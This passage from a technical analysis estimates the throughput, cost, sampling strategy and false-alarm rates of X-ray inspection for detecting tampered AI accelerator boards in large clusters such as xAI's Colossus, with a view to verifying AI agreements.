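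Even so, Apple doesn't rely on imaging to catch everything. It expects its supply-chain checks to make a large-scale hardware attack very expensive and likely to be discovered. It limits the damage from smaller attacks that escape detection by preventing anyone from steering a particular user's requests to a particular server.

### A cluster of 100,000 accelerators

The example below has 100,000 accelerators on 12,500 baseboards, with eight on each. This closely matches xAI's original Colossus cluster in Memphis. The computing engineer Glenn Lockwood describes Colossus as having over 100,000 NVIDIA H100 accelerators on standard eight-GPU HGX baseboards, which means about 12,500 servers.

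Suppose that a baseboard takes 5 minutes and a module takes 2, and that each machine is inspecting for 85% of every 24-hour day. All three figures are assumptions. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the work in machine-days (one machine running for one day) is:

- Baseboards: 12,500 × 5 / (1,440 × 0.85) ≈ 51 machine-days
- Modules: 100,000 × 2 / (1,440 × 0.85) ≈ 163 machine-days

The total is 214 machine-days, or 27 days for eight machines. With only one eight-hour shift a day, finishing within 30 days would take 22 machines.

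The next table replaces the round figures with the times estimated earlier from published board sizes and GÖPEL electronic's detector. The last row uses the 16 seconds per field from Flextronics' test on stacked packages.

| Inspection setting | Baseboards (machine-days) | Modules (machine-days) | Total | Machines needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures: 5 and 2 minutes | 51 | 163 | 214 | 8 |
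| 20 µm pixels, 2 s per field | 35 | 35 | 71 | 3 |
| 11 µm pixels, 2 s per field | 104 | 79 | 183 | 7 |
| 8 µm pixels, 2 s per field | 195 | 136 | 331 | 12 |
| 20 µm pixels, 16 s per field | 271 | 188 | 459 | 16 |

The round figures give nearly the same total as the 11 µm row, partly by luck. They allow too little time for the baseboards and too much for the modules, and these errors mostly cancel out.

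The right row of the table depends on what the inspector is looking for. An extra chip several millimetres wide would span more than a hundred pixels at 20 µm, so three machines might be enough to find one. Checking every solder ball under the packages with the finest ball spacing would require the smaller pixels. All these times are estimates, so the real figure could fall outside the table's range.

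### Larger clusters and a smaller order

The largest clusters of 2026 have several times as many accelerators. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks AI data centres, and its *Colossus 2* uses a SpaceX filing to estimate that xAI's second Memphis site had about 440,000 accelerators in June 2026. The estimate is made up of 110,000 accelerators from NVIDIA's GB200 generation and 330,000 from the newer GB300 generation.

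More recent figures are in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, so they have to be converted to chip counts. In June, Colossus 2 had 1.112 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per accelerator. Epoch AI now lists the site at 1.475 million, which would be roughly 584,000 accelerators if the mix of chips hasn't changed.

SpaceX, which merged with xAI in 2026, plans to go further. Its compute target for the end of 2027 could require more than two million of NVIDIA's next-generation accelerators, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*.

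Many orders are far smaller. *Pegatron unit ASRock Rack wins order to supply 587 GPU servers* (Jing, 2026) reports that the Japanese company Datasection ordered the servers for a data centre near Bangkok. They use NVIDIA's B200 accelerators. If each server has the usual eight, the order includes 4,696 accelerators.

The table below applies the round figures to all of these. A baseboard and its eight modules take 21 minutes to inspect, or about 2.6 minutes per accelerator. Colossus 2 uses NVIDIA's combined CPU and GPU boards, whose dimensions are not public, so the table assumes the same time per accelerator. Each machine costs $500,000, as in the earlier cost example.

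| Hardware | Accelerators | Machine-days | Machines needed to finish in 30 days | Price of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasection order | 4,696 | 10 | 1 | $0.5 million |
| 12,500 eight-chip baseboards | 100,000 | 214 | 8 | $4 million |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 440,000 | 944 | 32 | $16 million |
| Colossus 2, latest estimate | 584,000 | 1,252 | 42 | $21 million |
| SpaceX's possible expansion | 2 million | 4,289 | 143 | $72 million |

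One machine could finish the Datasection order in ten days. Buying a machine just for that order would cost about $106 per accelerator, compared with $40 for the 100,000-accelerator cluster. A small buyer would therefore do better to rent a machine or pay the factory to do the inspection.

The inspection workload grows more slowly than computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and the latest figure for Colossus 2 is almost 15 times as high. The number of accelerators has risen only about sixfold, because each one is more powerful. Larger packages and denser boards could offset some of this advantage by making inspection take longer.

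### The cost compared with the price of the hardware

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the site cost $12.9 billion after expansions brought it to 276,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $46,700 per H100-equivalent, or roughly $4.7 billion for 100,000 H100s. These figures cover the whole data centre, so the boards alone would cost less.

Imaging all the boards would require eight machines, costing $4 million in total. Having one operator at each machine day and night, at the $36 an hour used earlier, would add about $185,000. The total of $4.2 million is 0.09% of the cost of the cluster. Using the slowest row of the inspection table and the highest machine price, the job would require 16 machines at $1 million each, which is still about 0.3% of the cluster's cost.

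These figures include the full price of the machines for a single month of work. A manufacturer that used them all year would charge the job only for its share of depreciation and maintenance. Based on the annual costs estimated earlier, that share is about $69,000 for the eight machines. Adding the cost of the operators brings the total to roughly $250,000, or $2.50 per accelerator.

According to the working draft on low-trust verification, governments and companies will probably accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. X-ray imaging would be only one part of such a system, but even the expensive version would cost a small share of that 1%.

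The estimate leaves out the people who would have to examine the images the software flags. Their workload depends mainly on the number of false alarms and could be much larger than the machine operators' workload.

### Imaging in the factory or at the data centre

X-raying is easiest in the factory, before anyone fits the heat sinks, and conveyors there already move the boards between machines. If production of the 100,000 modules and their baseboards took three months, three machines could keep up. A factory that already X-rays its boards to check the soldering might be able to reuse some of those images.

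An image taken at the factory can't show whether someone later altered the board while fitting the heat sinks, during shipping or in the data centre. The buyer also has to trust whoever operates the machine and stores the images. Apple deals with both problems by sealing the server after imaging and bringing in an outside observer for the later checks.

Imaging at the data centre would catch later changes, but technicians would have to reach the boards first. For each server, they would have to:

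1. move its work to other servers and shut it down
2. disconnect any liquid cooling and take the server out of its rack
3. remove the baseboard, the modules and the heat sinks or cold plates
4. X-ray the nine boards
5. reassemble everything with fresh thermal material between the chips and their heat sinks
6. test the server before returning it to service

If handling takes 20 minutes per module, 100,000 modules require about 33,000 hours of labour. Finishing in a month would take nearly 200 full-time technicians, compared with eight X-ray machines. The 20 minutes is an assumption; at 10 minutes per module, the total would be about 17,000 hours, and at an hour it would be 100,000.

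Moving the boards to an inspection site would be a large job too. The 12,500 baseboards, with their modules and heat sinks, weigh 24 kg each, or 300 tonnes in total. Every trip would also give someone another chance to tamper with them.

#### Idle chips and broken modules

If an accelerator's $46,700 of capital lasts five years, each day out of service wastes about $26. Taking each server out of service for three days would cost $7.7 million across the cluster. Shutting down the whole cluster for a month would cost about $77 million, or 1.6% of its price. That alone would exceed the draft's ideal limit of 1%, so an operator would almost certainly inspect a few racks at a time.

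Lost rent could be higher than lost capital. The Decoder reports that one customer, probably Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $1.52 billion for computing in the second quarter of 2026. If that paid for all of Colossus 1 for the full quarter, the rent was about $60 a day per H100-equivalent, more than twice the capital figure. This estimate is rough because Anthropic signed its agreement for the site in May and began using Colossus 2 in June.

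But some of the idle time may cost nothing extra. Epoch AI says that AI data centres typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. An operator who X-rayed servers that were already out of service for repair would lose less, though those servers would not be a random sample.

Broken modules could cost as much as the inspection machines. If technicians cracked the exposed silicon on one module in 1,000, the cluster would lose 100 modules, worth up to $46,700 each, or $4.7 million in total.

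| Cost for 100,000 accelerators | Before heat sinks, in the factory | At the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Eight X-ray machines | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Machine operators | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Removing and refitting modules, 33,000 hours at $36 | – | $1.2 million |
| Broken modules, 1 in 1,000 | – | $4.7 million |
| Idle time, three days per server | – | $7.7 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $17.7 million |
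| Share of the cluster's cost | 0.09% | 0.4% |

The last three costs total $13.5 million, more than three times the cost of the X-ray work. They rest on assumptions about handling time, breakage and downtime that nobody appears to have measured for this purpose. If each server were offline for one day instead of three and technicians broke one module in 10,000, these three costs would fall to about $4.2 million, the same as the X-ray work. Technicians in a US data centre would probably cost more than $36 an hour.

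An operator could avoid most of the disassembly by X-raying complete baseboards in one of the taller versions of Omron's VT-X850. Technicians would still have to remove the baseboard from the server, but they could leave the eight modules in place. The coarser images might be good enough to find an added chip but would be much less reliable for checking individual solder joints.

### How many boards to image

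Taking a random sample can cut these costs dramatically, depending on how many boards someone has altered. If a share q of the boards is altered and the inspector images n boards at random, the chance of including at least one altered board is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of the boards are altered and 300 are imaged, the probability P that at least one of the imaged boards is altered is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. This probability hardly depends on the size of the cluster, so 300 boards would also be enough for a cluster ten times as large.

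A handful of altered boards is much harder to find. If k boards are altered and the inspector images a fraction f of the whole cluster, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about (1 − f)ᵏ. For a 95% chance of including at least one:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For five altered boards, f is 45%. The table applies this to the 12,500 baseboards, counting each baseboard and its eight modules as one unit that takes 21 minutes.

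| Altered units out of 12,500 | Units to image | Share of the cluster | Machine-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 (1%) | 295 | 2.4% | 5 |
| 50 | 730 | 6% | 13 |
| 10 | 3,240 | 26% | 56 |
| 5 | 5,630 | 45% | 97 |
| 1 | 11,875 | 95% | 204 |

Inspecting the sample in the first row would take one machine five days. Technicians would spend about 800 hours removing and refitting modules instead of 33,000.

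#### What the inspection is for

Checking compliance with an agreement about large-scale AI may require only a small sample. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines large-scale development as using thousands of high-end chips for several months. If a cheater had to alter at least 1,000 of the 100,000 modules to gain anything, inspecting 300 randomly chosen modules would be enough. In a cluster of 440,000 modules, 1,000 would be a smaller share, so the inspector would need to check about 1,300. The report also warns that random sampling methods may struggle to distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

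Deterrence can require even less imaging. The draft on low-trust verification assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, so a single discovery would ruin its plan. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. If that loss is ten times the expected gain, any chance above 10% is enough. If five of the 12,500 units are altered, imaging about 260 gives a 10% chance of catching at least one.

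A company worried about spies wants to find every altered board, because even a few might be enough to leak its data. If five boards were altered, it would have to image 99% of the cluster to have a 95% chance of finding all five, so it might as well image everything. Doing so in the factory would be far cheaper than doing it after installation.

Operators can also spread a sample over time. Imaging a new random 5% of the units every quarter would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of five altered units within three years. This would take 7,500 inspections, more than the 5,630 in the table, because some units would be inspected more than once. It could also catch alterations made after the first round, but an altered board could remain in use for years before it was inspected.

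In every case, the inspector must choose the boards at random and keep the choice secret until nobody can swap them. A supplier that knew which 300 boards the inspector would image could make sure those were genuine. A buyer who wants the 1% result for each of two suppliers needs 300 boards from each. This would apply to Colossus, because Lockwood reports that Supermicro and Dell each provided about half of its racks.

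These calculations all assume that the inspector recognises every altered board in the sample. If the inspector recognised only 80% of them, the sample needed would grow from about 300 boards to 375 for a 1% alteration rate, and from 45% of the cluster to 56% for five altered units. At a 40% detection rate, even imaging all 12,500 would give only a 92% chance of catching at least one of the five.

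## False alarms when checking boards for alterations

The cluster estimates take their imaging times from solder inspection. Those times also apply to a security check if it can use the same resolution and covers the same parts of the board. Error rates are harder to transfer because solder inspection tests whether each joint is sound, while a security check compares the board with a reference image, and two sound joints can look quite different.

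### Which factory figures carry over

A factory can roughly halve the imaging time for an accelerator module by imaging only the chip package, but an inspector looking for an added part has to image the whole module. At 11 µm per pixel, that takes an estimated 58 seconds instead of 28.

Checking the wiring inside a board is harder because its layers overlap in a 2D image. *Comparison of Different NDT Techniques for Evaluation of the Quality of PCBs* describes CT as better for separating them, but warns that metal components can cause streaks that hide detail. *Printed Wiring Assemblies (PWA) and Counterfeit Detection using Non-Destructive X-ray CT Analysis* (Walker, 2022) describes a scan of a 16-layer board at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Measuring the 25 µm wide copper rings around the plated holes required a resolution of 12 to 16 µm or finer. Under the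 earlier time model, imaging an HGX baseboard with pixels of that size would take 5 to 9 minutes, compared with the 5 minutes assumed for the cluster.

Separating the layers may be a bigger obstacle than pixel size. Walker's board was 2 mm thick, so its layers were about 0.14 mm apart. If a planar CT machine views the board at 45 degrees, the shadows of a 0.1 mm wide wire from different angles stop overlapping within 0.05 mm of its layer. The shadows of a 1 mm wide copper area take 0.5 mm to separate, which is more than three times the layer spacing. Walker instead used ordinary CT, turned the board through about 275 degrees and concentrated on the region around one large chip. The factory times don't cover that kind of scan.

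Escape rates for manufacturing defects don't carry over to alterations either. Inspection may miss fewer alterations, because an added chip is much larger than a head-in-pillow gap, but nobody seems to have measured how often X-ray comparison finds realistic ones. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed research on circuit board tampering and found that developers usually report which test alterations their method detected, but most use different test cases, so the methods are hard to compare.

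### Applying the factory false-call rate

Suppose an inspector ran ordinary solder inspection software on the cluster's 12,500 baseboards and 100,000 modules. At 500 false calls per million joints (ppmJ), a board with 20,000 joints averages ten false calls. The table applies this rate first to one such board per server, then to the roughly 182,000 joints on a baseboard and its eight modules.

| Joints per server | False calls per server | False calls in the cluster | Review time at 10 seconds each |
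|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 125,000 | 347 hours |
| 182,000 | 91 | 1.14 million | 3,160 hours |

The work in the first row would take two people about a month, and the work in the second would take 19 people about a month. At $36 an hour, the labour would cost $12,500 for the first row and $114,000 for the second, both small compared with the price of the cluster.

The bigger problem is that the results would reveal little about tampering. If each board averaged ten independent false calls, fewer than one of the 12,500 boards, on average, would pass without a flag. Reviewers could clear the good joints, but this would only confirm that the solder was sound. The software also takes joint locations and types from the design files, according to Electronic Design's *X-Ray Inspection Underpins Assembly Process Quality*. It therefore isn't designed to evaluate anything that isn't in the design.

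A security check would instead compare the whole image with a reference. It doesn't need to judge solder quality, so its software could ignore ordinary solder variation and flag far fewer joints. How well that works depends on how much unaltered boards differ from one another.

### How unaltered boards differ

Voids are the most common difference inside a joint. Rigaku's *Solder Voids in PCB* gives the industry limit as 25% of the joint's area in a 2D image, while I-Connect007 reports 30%. In a ball 0.5 mm wide, a single void at the 25% limit is 0.25 mm wide, or about 12 pixels across at 20 µm per pixel. Two acceptable boards can have voids of this size in different balls, so subtracting one image from the other would leave marks at many joints.

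Solder also sets in slightly different shapes, and components sit in slightly different positions. *A Case Study of Selected Photographic Inspection Techniques for a Transparency Regime* (Pitts, Dahl and colleagues, 2003) attributes the shapes to local cooling and the flow of the molten metal. The study used photographs, but an X-ray image would show many of the same differences.

Manufacturers sometimes substitute an equivalent part from another supplier. Esch, Desimone and Lakis (2016), in *Preliminary report for using X-rays as verification and authentication tool*, X-rayed two chips that do the same job and fit the same holes but were made over 20 years apart. Internal wiring was visible in the older chip but not in the newer one, probably because the newer chip contains a metal shield. Comparing X-rays without accounting for such a substitution would flag a legitimate part.

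Substitutions are easier to handle if the software checks each part separately. If ten parts on a board each have two approved versions, the board has 1,024 legitimate configurations, but the software needs only 20 reference images of individual parts.

Design revisions affect many boards at once. If 30% of the baseboards have a revised layout, comparing them all with the original layout produces 3,750 false alarms. An inspector can clear these alarms together by adding a reference for the new revision, if there is independent evidence that the revision is genuine.

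Repairs are harder to deal with because they leave the same kinds of marks as tampering. Pitts and colleagues obtained before-and-after photographs of boards that a vendor had repaired. The repairs had changed the shape of the solder, discoloured the board and in some cases added a cable. If technicians repair 1% of 12,500 boards, repairs alone could cause 125 alarms. Inspectors could use repair records to explain these alarms, but they would have to trust the records.

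#### Choosing the reference

Many of these differences disappear if the inspector compares each board with an earlier image of itself. In *X-ray Image Registration Technique*, Cardoso of Creative Electron proposes X-raying a device when it is shipped and comparing later images with that first one.

| Difference | Compared with another good board | Compared with its own earlier image |
|---|---|---|
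| Voids and solder shape | Differ at many joints | Mostly unchanged unless someone reheats the joint |
| Position of components | Differs slightly | Unchanged |
| Substitute parts and design revisions | Differ on affected boards | Unchanged unless someone replaces a part |
| Repairs | Differ | Differ if made after the first image |
| Bowing of the board | Differs | May differ, because mounting and heat can bend the board |

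Comparing a board with an earlier image of it can't reveal alterations made before that image was taken. Esch and colleagues suggest subtracting before-and-after images to check that metal parts haven't changed, but say it would be very hard to argue that this technique can show that new equipment matches its specification.

That initial check needs a trusted board or trusted design files. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) points out that good reference boards are hard to get because a trustworthy factory has to make them. It proposes calculating the expected result from the design files, although its method uses electrical measurements rather than X-ray images. Harrison and colleagues say that physical inspection usually needs reference images because it is hard to measure reliably without them.

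### How software compares two images

*ChangeChip* (2021) describes software that compares photographs of circuit boards. X-ray software could follow much the same steps:

1. Find distinctive points in both images and match each point with its closest counterpart.
2. Use the matched pairs to calculate how to move one image so that it lines up with the other.
3. Adjust the brightness so that both images have the same distribution of light and dark.
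4. Look for the differences that remain.

Some matches in the first step will be wrong, so ChangeChip discards doubtful ones. The paper cites an estimate that this removes about 90% of the wrong matches and fewer than 5% of the correct ones. If 400 of 1,000 matches are wrong, about 40 wrong matches and at least 570 correct ones remain. Solder balls look too similar to be good landmarks, so software for large BGAs would have to rely on other features, such as holes and board edges.

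Small alignment errors matter at X-ray resolution. Rotating an HGX baseboard by half a degree moves its far edges by about 2.4 mm, or 120 pixels at 20 µm. Software can correct this by rotating the image back. A bow in the board is harder to correct because it moves different parts of the image by different amounts. In a view tilted by 45 degrees, a 2 mm bow shifts the highest part of the board by 2 mm in the image, so the software has to measure the bow or align each region separately.

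Little, Weber and Wilson (2015) say in *Cooperative Verification Using Radiography Behind an Information Barrier* that subtracting one X-ray image from another fails quickly even with minor variations. They instead reduced each image to a list of features and compared the lists. In simulated images of an electronic timer 10 cm long, the method tolerated moderate noise, blur and changes in X-ray energy. It also worked without the features' positions, which could let an inspector check an item without seeing its design.

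The simulations changed the imaging conditions but not the timer, so they don't measure how well the method finds a small alteration. Without position information, the method scores only the whole item and can't show the inspector which part is suspicious.

Software also has to allow for normal variation after aligning the images. *Automatic detection of defects in high reliability components* (2022) describes two ways to do this in CT scans. One program generates a defect-free version of the scan and looks for differences from the original. The other builds a statistical model of normal images and flags whatever doesn't fit. Both gave good results for manufacturing defects, but that doesn't show how well they would detect deliberate alterations.

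### Evidence that a comparison can ignore solder variation

The simplest reason to expect fewer false alarms is that a chip is much larger than a void. At 20 µm per pixel, a void 0.25 mm wide covers about 120 pixels, while a chip 2 mm square covers 10,000. Software could therefore ignore differences as small as the voids and still flag the chip, but it would also miss alterations that small.

Esch and colleagues tested whether X-ray images can reveal a part added to a circuit board. They imaged one board before and after adding a wire, using a portable X-ray source and a dental X-ray detector with 20 µm pixels. The wire was visible in the second image, but the system couldn't show the circuits inside chips. Because the test used only one board and the people examining it knew about the change, it doesn't show how often this method would raise false alarms.

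Walker's comparison was closer to a real inspection. The board measured 11 by 16 inches (28 by 41 cm), about half the area of an HGX baseboard. Sandia's software can compare each layer with a "golden copy" and with the design files. The analysis found a broken wire and a copper ring narrower than the required 25 µm. One layer was rotated roughly half a degree or more and shifted about 25 to 75 µm relative to the design.

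These differences came from poor workmanship, but Walker notes that they could easily raise suspicion of a counterfeit. The comparison found real differences, but an inspector looking for tampering would still have to investigate them. In the abstract for the same talk, Walker (2022) warns that image errors caused by components on the board can increase the time people spend per item. A person also had to align the images with the design files by hand.

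*TREX-F* (Sarkar, Maitra and colleagues, 2025) uses the variation between boards, turning solder defects and other tiny irregularities in CT images into a fingerprint for each board. On three models of small computer board, including the Arduino Uno and Raspberry Pi 4, the fingerprints identified authentic boards with an average accuracy of at least 95%. This supports comparing each board with its own earlier image. But if 5% of genuine boards failed to match, checking the cluster would still produce 625 false alarms.

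Factory experience gives some indirect support. According to Electronic Design, comparing boards with stored data from known good ones raised short-circuit detection from 90–95% to nearly 100%. This is an industry claim that covers one type of solder defect and includes no false-call rate. SMT007 Magazine describes an AI model that correctly located missing screws in X-ray images of phones after training on images labelled good or bad.

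The evidence shows that X-ray comparison can reveal some physical changes, and that software can compensate for many differences in how two images were taken, but it doesn't show how often a comparison would wrongly flag an unaltered accelerator board. Harrison and colleagues know of no comprehensive study of how manufacturing variation affects tamper detection.

### Finding five altered boards among 12,500

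To see how much the false-alarm rate matters, suppose five of the 12,500 baseboards are altered and a comparison detects 95% of altered boards. Here, the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered boards that the comparison flags. The last column shows how many false calls per million joints would produce that rate on a board with 20,000 joints, if errors were independent.

| False-alarm rate per board | False alarms | Altered boards flagged | Share of flagged boards that are altered | Equivalent rate per joint |
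|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,250 | 4.75 | 0.4% | 5.3 ppmJ |
| 1% | 125 | 4.75 | 3.7% | 0.5 ppmJ |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 4.75 | 28% | 0.05 ppmJ |
| 0.01% | 1.2 | 4.75 | 79% | 0.005 ppmJ |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about one flagged board in 27 is altered, because unaltered boards far outnumber altered ones. The inspector would still get 125 alarms if nobody had altered any boards. A flag alone is therefore weak evidence of tampering, but it is a reason to look more closely.

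A false-alarm rate of 1% per board is also far lower than ordinary solder inspection could achieve. It corresponds to 0.5 ppmJ, a thousandth of the 500 ppmJ used earlier. A comparison that ignores most solder variation might achieve it, but no published test of accelerator boards has shown this.

Replacing all 130 flagged baseboards, each with eight accelerators at up to $46,700 apiece, would cost as much as $49 million, about 1% of the price of the cluster. Inspectors would need a cheaper way to find out which alarms were false.

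Cryptography could reduce the number of parts that inspectors need to compare. Harrison and colleagues explain that chips can authenticate one another and encrypt their communications, so that a device added to the wires between them can't read the data or change it undetected. This doesn't protect power supplies, analogue parts or simple control circuits. If inspectors compared only a tenth of the board and false alarms were spread evenly across it, a 1% false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.1%.

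### A second, slower scan

An inspector could scan every board quickly and then rescan only the flagged ones in more detail. Suppose the second scan takes two hours per board, also detects 95% of altered boards, and wrongly flags 1% of unaltered ones. If its errors are independent of the first scan's, about 4.5 altered boards and 1.2 unaltered ones remain flagged. The share of flagged boards that are altered rises from 4% to 78%.

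If machines run for 85% of the day, rescanning the 130 flagged boards takes about 13 machine-days, compared with 1,225 to scan all 12,500 boards this way. The quick scans of all the baseboards and modules take 214 machine-days, so the rescans add only 6%.

The table also shows a more sensitive first scan, which detects 99% of altered boards but also flags 5% of unaltered ones. The last row is based on the assumption that half of the first scan's false alarms come from real but legitimate differences, and that the second scan flags all of these again.

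| Method | Boards rescanned | Altered boards left | Unaltered boards left | Time for second scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scan only | 0 | 4.75 | 125 | – |
| Two independent scans | 130 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 13 machine-days |
| More sensitive first scan | 630 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 62 machine-days |
| Half of false alarms are real differences | 130 | 4.5 | 63 | 13 machine-days |

The last row is the most worrying. A sharper image can resolve an alarm caused by noise or poor alignment, but it will only confirm that the board has a substitute part or a repair. For those alarms, the second step should use different evidence, such as supplier records or a physical examination of the part. In the Flextronics tests, repeating the same X-ray inspection changed few results.

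A second scan also gives the inspector another chance to miss an altered board. With one scan, the chance of flagging all five altered boards is 0.95⁵, or 77%. With two, it falls to 60%, because a board must fail both scans to be flagged. This drop matters to a company trying to remove every compromised board, but hardly matters if one confirmed alteration is enough to expose a cheating state. The more sensitive first scan raises the chance of finding all five to 74% and requires 500 more rescans.

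### Measuring the error rates

Testing whether a comparison is good enough would require a group of unaltered boards and a group with known alterations. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz proposes this approach for checking equipment against its design and recommends blind tests, in which one organisation prepares the examples and another tries to identify the altered ones.

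By the 3/n rule, checking 300 unaltered boards without a false alarm would suggest a false-alarm rate below 1%, and checking 3,000 would suggest a rate below 0.1%. Detecting all 60 altered boards in a test would support a detection rate above 95%, but only for alterations like those tested.

The unaltered boards should come from several factories, production periods and design revisions. Otherwise the comparison could do well in the test but then wrongly flag thousands of boards when a supplier changes a part. A manufacturer of accelerator boards could supply these fairly easily, but altered boards would be harder to provide because someone would have to make them on purpose.

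This kind of testing is still at an early stage, even in arms control. *Laser Based Ultrasound for Verification of Circuit Card Assemblies* (2024) predicts that checks for altered circuit boards will be important in future treaties, but reports only an initial evaluation of its method, which uses ultrasound instead of X-rays.
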